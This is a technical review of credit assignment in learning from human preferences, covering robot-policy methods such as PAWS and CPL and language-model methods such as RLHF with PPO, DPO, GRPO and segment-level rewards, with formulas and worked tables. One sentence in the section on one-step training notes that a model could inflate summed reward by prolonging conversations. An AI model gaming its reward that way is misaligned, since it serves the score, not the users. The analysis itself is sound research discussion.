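### When each update should win

Taranovic and colleagues expect single-step weights to do better when noise affects each action independently. The calculation for normally distributed advantages supports this, but it assumes that the step scores are correct. An extension of the calculation shows how accurate learned scores have to be for single-step weights to do better. Neither the calculation nor the extension comes from their paper.

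Suppose that a segment has N steps and that ρ is the correlation between the true advantages of any two of its steps. If ρ is 1, a segment is equally good throughout. If ρ is 0, one step reveals nothing about the next. Let r_step be the correlation between learned and true advantages for single steps, and r_seg the same correlation for whole segments. If all these quantities are normally distributed and both updates have the same effective sample size as a share of the data, step weights favour the better action more strongly when

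r_step > r_seg × √((1 + (N − 1)ρ) / N).

The right-hand side is the accuracy step scores would have if the model split each segment's score evenly among its steps. An even split makes the two updates identical, so step weights do better only if the learned scores contain more information about single steps than an even split would. The table gives the accuracy step scores need for this when segments have 64 steps and r_seg is 0.9.

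| Correlation between steps (ρ) | Accuracy that step scores must exceed |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.11 |
| 0.1 | 0.30 |
| 0.25 | 0.46 |
| 0.5 | 0.64 |
| 1 | 0.90 |

Even quite inaccurate step scores help when noise affects each action independently, but if one segment comes from an expert and the other from a beginner, step scores must be nearly as accurate as segment scores to work as well. If λ was well chosen in both cases, the direct test on Meta-World implies that the learned step scores were worse than an even split.

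Independent noise also makes accurate step scores harder to learn, because the comparisons are based on the same uninformative segment totals. To do better than an even split, the model has to match similar steps across many segments, and 50 comparisons may not be enough. Step weights should do better when quality varies within segments and there are enough comparisons, or other information, to locate the variation. Running PAWS and its step-level counterpart on recordings with independent noise would be an easy test, but nobody has done it yet.

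Hejna's team added such noise to policies that succeeded about half the time, so Taranovic and colleagues are only partly right that earlier work simulated poor behaviour by adding it to expert actions. In *Policy-labeled Preference Learning*, Cho and colleagues also tested recordings that mixed two policies, with success rates of about 20% and 50%, and added noise to both. Those recordings vary in skill between segments and in quality within them.

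On these mixed recordings with one comparison per segment, P-IQL had an average success rate of 57.8% over six Meta-World tasks, compared with 40.4% for CPL and 44.0% for imitating the preferred segments. P-IQL beat CPL on all six tasks, both here and when Cho's team compared every possible pair. CPL gives all the actions in a segment the same multiplier, so a step-level method clearly beat one kind of whole-segment update here. This doesn't show that P-IQL would beat PAWS, because CPL also lacks a utility model and a value function. The weak result for imitation suggests that picking out the preferred segments isn't always enough.

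Which method scores higher also depends on details of the data. Hejna's team had found CPL ahead of P-IQL on its own recordings, and Cho's team closely reproduced the CPL scores there on every task except Plate Slide. In its new recordings, Cho's team kept what happened after the robot had succeeded, which Hejna's team had cut. The new labels were also probably noisier, because Cho's team did not retrain the labelling model on the recordings. PPL, the Cho team's own method, averaged 66.2% on the mixed recordings, but P-IQL still did better on three of the six tasks, sometimes only slightly.

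### Step rewards from whole segments

*PrefO2O* (2026) avoids the mismatch without giving up step-level learning. It trains a reward model on whole segments and computes the reward for each step by applying the model to the most recent H steps, where H is the length of the training segments. The model's inputs are therefore always the length it was trained on, and an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm still receives one reward per step.

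This sounds as if it would blur the credit over H steps, but a value function can undo most of the blurring. Suppose that the model's score for a window is the sum of hidden step scores g. The score of one step then appears in the reward for that step and in each of the next H − 1 rewards. With discounting, its total contribution to the return is

g × (1 + γ + γ² + … + γ^(H−1)).

Except near the end of an episode, where fewer windows remain, the factor in brackets is the same for every step, so multiplying by it doesn't change which policy is best. If the episode ends as soon as the door opens, the final pull counts only once, while earlier steps count up to H times. Each reward also depends on steps that the current state may not record, which adds noise to the value estimates. PrefO2O's model scores an encoding of the whole window, so the sum is only an approximation. PrefO2O also keeps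 collecting experience with its policy, so it would need to be adapted to compare it fairly with PAWS on fixed recordings.

Such a comparison doesn't seem to exist yet, and neither does a replication of PAWS by another group. The SP3O experiments by Assmus and colleagues don't include a step-level update.

### Step credit from measured outcomes

Recent work on language-model agents supports the idea that step weights help when the credit for each step is reliable. In these tests, the success or failure of each attempt is known from the task, so step scores don't have to be inferred from comparisons. *TSBPO* (2026) trains an agent on WebShop, a simulated online shop, with credit for both whole attempts and single steps. Without the step credit, its success rate over 3,000 test episodes fell from 81.1% to 75.9%, a drop of 5.2 points (95% interval 2.5 to 7.8).

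Too much step credit can make results worse, even with measured outcomes. *AdaStep* (2026) adds w times the step credit to the credit for the whole attempt. On WebShop and on ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks, a moderate w improved results but a large one made them worse. Adjusting w for each group of decisions worked better than any fixed value tested. For human comparisons, this suggests trying an intermediate weight and letting the step scores change it only as far as the labels justify.

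How often a shared weight pushes the policy in the wrong direction depends on the task. *ForkGRPO* (2026) estimates how each segment of a language model's answer changes the expected reward. Only about 1% to 5% of the segments in successful answers lowered the expected reward, so rewarding every segment of a successful answer was rarely a mistake. It was more common to penalise useful segments because the answer failed. PAWS makes a milder version of this second error because its weights are never negative.

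## Whether the argument carries over to language models

Taranovic and colleagues argue that the case for segment-level updates applies directly to chatbots, which also learn from people's comparisons, but they ran no experiments on text. Whether they are right depends on how closely a written response resembles a segment of a robot's behavior and on how chatbot training assigns credit.

### A response as a segment

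A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. In the terms used for robots, the model is the policy, each token is an action, and the prompt plus everything written so far is the state. A run of consecutive tokens is a segment, and a complete response is a trajectory that ends when the model stops writing.

People usually compare complete responses. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) introduced InstructGPT, a version of the language model GPT-3 trained to follow instructions. The researchers hired 40 contractors to write example responses and rank the model's outputs. A ranking of four outputs contains six comparisons. The contractors never said which words made one output better, but the labels were still very effective. People preferred the outputs of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters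 to those of GPT-3 with 175 billion.

Responses are in some ways easier to compare than robot clips. Two responses to the same prompt start from the same state, and both run to the end. Adding a token to a text always gives the same result, so luck plays no part after the model has chosen its words. Under these conditions, partial return, regret, and reward plus future return all predict the same choices, so it matters much less which one people judge by. It matters more when the conversation continues, because the user's next message is uncertain and the rater hasn't seen it.

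Assigning credit within a response may be harder, though. A response of 500 tokens has nearly eight times as many actions as a 64-step robot segment. PAWS separates good actions from bad ones by averaging over segments that pass through similar states, but two responses to one prompt share a state only until their first different token. After that, the averaging depends on how well the network generalises between similar texts. A large language model probably does this much better than a small robot policy, but the PAWS experiments don't measure how much better.

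### What the reward model scores

According to Taranovic and colleagues, standard RLHF for language models trains a reward model to score each token from comparisons of whole responses, then optimises the policy token by token. This would repeat the mismatch they found in robotics.

The first half of this description doesn't fit the usual method. The reward model of Ouyang and colleagues learns to predict which output people prefer, and PPO uses its result as a single reward. Knox and colleagues describe the reward in this system as zero until the model has chosen the final token. *Sailing by the Stars* (2025), a survey of learning from rewards, also describes this design as the common one. A transformer outputs one number for each response, and the Bradley-Terry loss trains it on pairs of responses. The reward model therefore scores complete responses both in training and in use, and it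 produces no token scores that the comparisons could leave undetermined.

PPO does update the policy token by token, and it relies on a critic to give different tokens different weights. Here the critic estimates the value of an unfinished response, meaning the score that the finished response will get on average. In the simplest version, with no discounting, the advantage of a token is the change in this estimate:

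A(token t) = V(text after token t) − V(text before token t).

For the last token, the reward model's actual score replaces the first term. Suppose the prompt is "What is the capital of Australia?" A correct answer scores 1 and a wrong one scores 0. The model answers correctly 60% of the time, and this time it writes "The capital is Canberra". In the table, the first three words count as one step.

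| Critic | Value before "The capital is" | Value after it | Credit for "The capital is" | Credit for "Canberra" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Inaccurate | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.4 |

Both critics give the same total, just as several scorings of the door segment had the same sum. But training can expose the second critic's mistake. Responses that begin with "The capital is" score 0.6 on average, so fitting the critic to the final scores lowers its estimate for that opening from 0.9 toward 0.6. The final score gives the critic a target for each unfinished response, whereas a robot's utility model never gets a target for a single step.

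A weaker version of the argument holds for language models, because a critic can still be inaccurate in practice. Guo, Xu and colleagues (2025) say in *Segment Policy Optimization* that the main weakness of token-level methods such as PPO is that an accurate critic is hard to train. An inaccurate critic's token weights may do more harm than a single weight for the whole response, for the same reason that poor step scores do in robotics.

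The reward model can also fail on unfamiliar responses. Ouyang and colleagues took most of their comparisons from models that had only learned to imitate example responses, and fewer from models already trained with PPO. As the policy improves, its responses become less like the ones people compared. Giving each response a single weight wouldn't remove this distribution shift.

The mismatch that Taranovic's team describes does appear when developers use a separate reward for every token. *Adaptive Segment-level Reward* (Li, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) reports that the variance of token rewards is often 10 to 100 times that of rewards for whole responses, and that even small differences in style between the reward model and the policy can make token scores fluctuate dramatically.

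### A reply as one action

Knox and colleagues instead treat the whole reply as one action, because a user responds only to the finished reply. They treat writing it token by token as a way of choosing that action. A conversation is then a sequence of such actions, and comparing two replies means comparing two one-step segments.

On the usual account, the learned score is the reward for that step. Developers of ChatGPT and similar systems then train the model to maximise the score of each reply separately, which is equivalent to setting the discount factor to zero. Knox and colleagues point out that nobody has justified this choice. Rewards are supposed to add up over a whole task, and a reply can affect everything that follows it. Comparisons of one-step segments can't show which discount factor is right.

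The choice makes sense if people judge by regret. Reward and advantage share one loss, so in that case the same training code estimates the optimal advantage, which already includes a reply's effect on the rest of the conversation. Under this interpretation, chatbot training mistakes a learned advantage for the reward of a one-step problem, but the mistake does no harm.

Suppose a user asks for help with a tax form but doesn't mention a country. One reply guesses the country and gives instructions, while the other asks which country the user means. A rater who counts only what each reply delivers will prefer the guess, but one who considers where the conversation is heading may prefer the question. One-step training can teach the model to ask, but only if raters judge the second way often enough.

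The regret interpretation therefore depends on raters being able to foresee how a conversation will go. The direct evidence for regret comes from people judging routes on a map whose rules they had learned, where outcomes are easier to predict than in a conversation. If raters mostly judge the immediate reply, the training really is short-sighted. Adding up the scores over a conversation would be a risky fix, because if every score were slightly too high, the model could raise its total by prolonging the conversation.

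This reading supports using whole responses as the unit for learning a score. It does not cover how to divide the score among tokens, and Knox and colleagues deliberately take no position on that.

### One weight for every token

DPO does without both a reward model and a critic. Let y_w be the preferred response to a prompt x, y_l the rejected one, and π_ref a fixed reference model. In the form that Li and colleagues give, the loss for one comparison is

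loss = −log logistic(β log[π(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x)] − β log[π(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x)]),

where β scales the scores. The log-probability of a response is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens:

log π(y | x) = Σₜ log π(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁).

DPO therefore compares two sums of token scores. The same loss is the KL variant of CPL without its bias term if each token counts as an action, and the one-step case of CPL if the whole response counts as one action.

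DPO, like CPL but unlike the usual reward model, has the mismatch that Taranovic's team describes. If a preferred response has 100 tokens, making each one 1% more probable has the same effect on the loss as making one unlikely token 2.7 times as probable, but the two changes could lead to very different behaviour on other prompts.

Like CPL, DPO gives all the tokens in a response the same weight, even when only some of them make it better or worse. Li and colleagues give the example of a rejected answer that quotes a proverb correctly. DPO lowers the probability of the proverb's words along with those of the mistake.

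Choosing pairs that share a beginning can reduce this problem. If two 100-token responses share their first 80 tokens, the terms for those tokens are identical and cancel, so the comparison affects only the last 20. Robot segments that differ only in their last action isolate that action in the same way. Step-DPO, a 2024 method for mathematical reasoning, compares segments that start from the same state. However, someone has to produce such pairs, because two independent responses rarely share more than their first few words.

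Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) is closer to a segment-level update. Jung, Ramesh and colleagues (2026), in *Targeting Pivotal Decisions for Credit Assignment in Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, describe a version for tasks that either succeed or fail. The model makes G attempts at the same task, and every token it writes in attempt i gets the weight

Aᵢ = Rᵢ − (R₁ + R₂ + … + R_G) / G,

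where R is 1 for success and 0 for failure. If three of eight attempts succeed, every token in those three gets 0.625 and every token in the other five gets −0.375. The group's average estimates the value of the starting state, so GRPO doesn't need a critic.

| Method | Weight on a token | Same weight throughout the response? |
|---|---|---|
| Standard RLHF with PPO | Change in the critic's estimate | No |
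| DPO | β(1 − P) if preferred, −β(1 − P) if rejected | Yes |
| GRPO | Score minus the group's average | Yes |
| PAWS | exp(A(τ)/λ) | Yes |

Here P is the probability that the current model gives to the person's choice, and the table leaves out clipping and KL penalties. Like PAWS, GRPO gives all of an attempt's tokens the same advantage. But GRPO measures that advantage on fresh attempts and can use it to make bad attempts less likely, while PAWS learns the advantage from fixed comparisons and only imitates.

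GRPO is now a common basis for training language-model agents, so using one weight per response is already normal. Researchers in this area mostly have the opposite complaint to Taranovic's team. Jung and colleagues object that using the same weight throughout a response can reinforce mistakes in successful attempts and penalise useful progress in failed ones.

### Units between a token and a response

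If a whole response is too coarse and a single token too noisy, the best unit may lie in between. Li and colleagues express this trade-off as an error formula. Divide a response into K segments, and give every token in segment k the same reward r_k instead of its own true reward rₜ. If c² is the variance of the noise in a token's measured reward, the total error is

error = Σₖ Σ_{t in segment k} (rₜ − r_k)² + c²K.

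The first term measures how much the true rewards vary within segments, and the second grows with the number of segments. Suppose c² is 0.5 and a response has 12 tokens, where the true reward is 1 for each of the first eight tokens and −1 for each of the last four.

| Unit | Segments | Error from sharing a reward | Error from noise | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole response | 1 | 10.7 | 0.5 | 11.2 |
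| Two equal halves | 2 | 5.3 | 1.0 | 6.3 |
| Two segments, cut after the eighth token | 2 | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Single tokens | 12 | 0 | 6.0 | 6.0 |

A segment in the right place is far better than either extreme, but one in the wrong place can be worse than no segments. The formula's noise term is c²K only if r_k is the average of the measured rewards in the segment and their errors are independent, so that averaging cancels much of the noise. Li and colleagues don't state this assumption, and they also allow r_k to be the reward of the segment's last token. Every token then has the full error of that one measurement, and longer segments don't reduce the noise.

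Splitting text at punctuation, the obvious way to find segments, often fails in ordinary writing. Li and colleagues give the example "A bee is a kind of fruit, which is incorrect", where the part before the comma is false but the whole sentence is true. They also found that, on general tasks, even well-trained models that score separate steps were less accurate than models that score whole responses.

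Their own method scores every token with a reward model and starts a new segment where the score changes sharply from one token to the next. A rule borrowed from electronics, the Schmitt trigger, stops small fluctuations from creating many tiny segments. Training then leaves out tokens whose scores contradict the overall verdict. In a preferred response, these are the tokens that score no higher than a baseline. In a rejected response, they are the tokens that score above it, so the correctly quoted proverb would no longer count against the model.

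In this method, the labels come from a reward model, and nobody compares the segments directly. The team trained the reward model on HelpSteer, a set of annotated chatbot responses, and PRM800K, in which people marked the individual steps of mathematical solutions. The step labels give the reward model direct information about parts of a response, which the robot comparisons never did. The method also uses the token scores only to decide what to leave out, so an error affects training only if it moves a score across the baseline. This makes the method less sensitive to bad scores than an update that uses their exact size.

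Li and colleagues trained two open models, with seven and eight billion parameters. They added their method to PPO, DPO and rejection sampling, which trains on a model's best responses. Their main model won 86% of comparisons against the original model, an improvement of over 10% compared with the same training without the method. On standard tests of knowledge, mathematics and programming, the average gain was 1.3%.

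The larger gain was measured by GPT-4 and three annotators on 1,000 test examples from the same two datasets as the training prompts, so it may partly reflect a good match between the reward model and the test. It also isn't clear that the segments caused the gain. The rule for leaving tokens out could be applied to one token at a time, so the benefit may come from removing contradictory tokens rather than from grouping the rest.

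### Sentences as segments

SP3O, which estimates policy gradients directly from segment comparisons, doesn't need token scores to find its segments. Assmus and colleagues tested it on text with sentences as segments. They trained GPT-J, an open language model with six billion parameters, to continue provocative prompts without toxic language. At each training step, the model wrote two continuations of up to 64 tokens for each of eight prompts.

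Online DPO and P3O compared the two continuations of each prompt. For SP3O, the team split all the continuations into sentences at full stops, question marks and exclamation marks, then paired the sentences at random. The two sentences in a pair could come from different prompts or from the same continuation. The judge was Detoxify, a program that rates the toxicity of a text from 0 to 1. The team treated the text with the lower rating as preferred and dropped any pair whose ratings differed by less than 0.05.

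The team ran each method for 2,000 steps with five random seeds, then compared toxicity at equal KL divergence from the original model. Equal divergence matters because a model can always become less toxic by moving far from its original behaviour, for instance by writing very little. SP3O consistently did better than Online DPO but about the same as P3O, so judging sentences had no clear advantage over judging whole continuations at this length.

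SP3O's advantage appeared when the team raised the limit on continuations to 128 and 256 tokens. As the continuations grew, SP3O reached low toxicity sooner, while P3O and Online DPO became slower. The relation between toxicity and KL divergence stayed similar for every method, so longer texts affected learning speed more than the quality of the result.

The number of comparisons could explain much of this. If sentences average 16 tokens, 16 continuations of 64 tokens contain 64 sentences, which make 32 pairs for SP3O. At 256 tokens they make 128 pairs, while P3O and Online DPO get eight at either length. As in the robot experiments, the judge sees about the same amount of material for each method but makes many more comparisons for SP3O. A person might find it harder to make 128 decisions than eight.

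The test may also have favoured SP3O when models trained on longer continuations. The team evaluated every model on 64-token continuations, even those that had trained on 256 tokens. A verdict on 256 tokens depends mostly on text after the first 64, so the whole-continuation methods get weaker feedback on the part being tested. SP3O still gets separate verdicts on the early sentences.

Toxicity is also unusually easy to assign to individual sentences. An insult is toxic wherever it occurs, so a judge can rate each sentence alone. A step in a proof or an argument may be useful only because of a later step, and a judge who sees only that step would miss this. In the theory behind SP3O, the judge adds an estimate of what will follow the segment, but the toxicity judge had no such estimate.

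The text version also differs from the theory by using +1 or −1 for each pair instead of an estimated difference in return, and by averaging log-probabilities over tokens instead of summing them, which keeps long sentences from dominating. The experiment therefore supports comparing sentences as a practical idea more than it supports the SP3O theorem. GPT-J, from 2021, is also far weaker than current models, and no person provided any labels.

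### When the result can be checked

For mathematics problems and many agent tasks, a program can check whether the final answer is right, so a segment's value can be measured directly. One can let the model finish several times from the start of the segment and several times from its end. The difference between the two success rates estimates the segment's advantage. Guo and colleagues use this approach without a critic and report accuracy 6 to 12 percentage points above PPO and GRPO on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Measuring every segment takes a lot of computation, so Jung and colleagues have another language model compare successful and failed attempts and propose one segment that may have made the difference. If that segment's measured advantage is positive, they add it to the GRPO weight of the segment's tokens. Average performance on three agent tasks rose by 9.9% relative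 to GRPO for a model with two billion parameters and by 7.1% for one with four billion. With few continuations, however, keeping only positive measurements also gives bonuses to segments that scored well by chance. If a segment has no effect and the model succeeds half the time, eight continuations from each end would still give it an average bonus of about 0.10 before scaling.

Kumar, Wu and Suley (2026), in *Knowing When to Ask*, use a critic instead of repeated continuations. They divide an attempt where the model calls a tool, such as a search engine, and where it finishes summarising the result. The critic learns from final outcomes to predict success at each of these points, and the change in its prediction over a segment is that segment's advantage. With a seven-billion-parameter model, their system was 6.7 points more accurate than the best rival, PPO with a token-level critic, on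 three sets of questions that require searching. This is one of the closest parallels to the comparison of updates in PAWS, but it is a less clean test because the two systems also handle tools differently.

A fixed set of human comparisons doesn't allow such measurements, because nobody can go back and ask the raters about eight other endings to the same response. Instead, the chatbot could write several endings from any point in a response, and a reward model could score each finished response. The average score would estimate the value at that point. Since the reward model would never score a fragment, this would avoid the mismatch between training and use. This proposal follows from how reward models for whole responses work and doesn't come from these papers. It suits text because a language model can resume from any recorded point, which a robot with only a fixed dataset can't do. The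 estimates would still contain the reward model's errors, and each one would require several extra responses.
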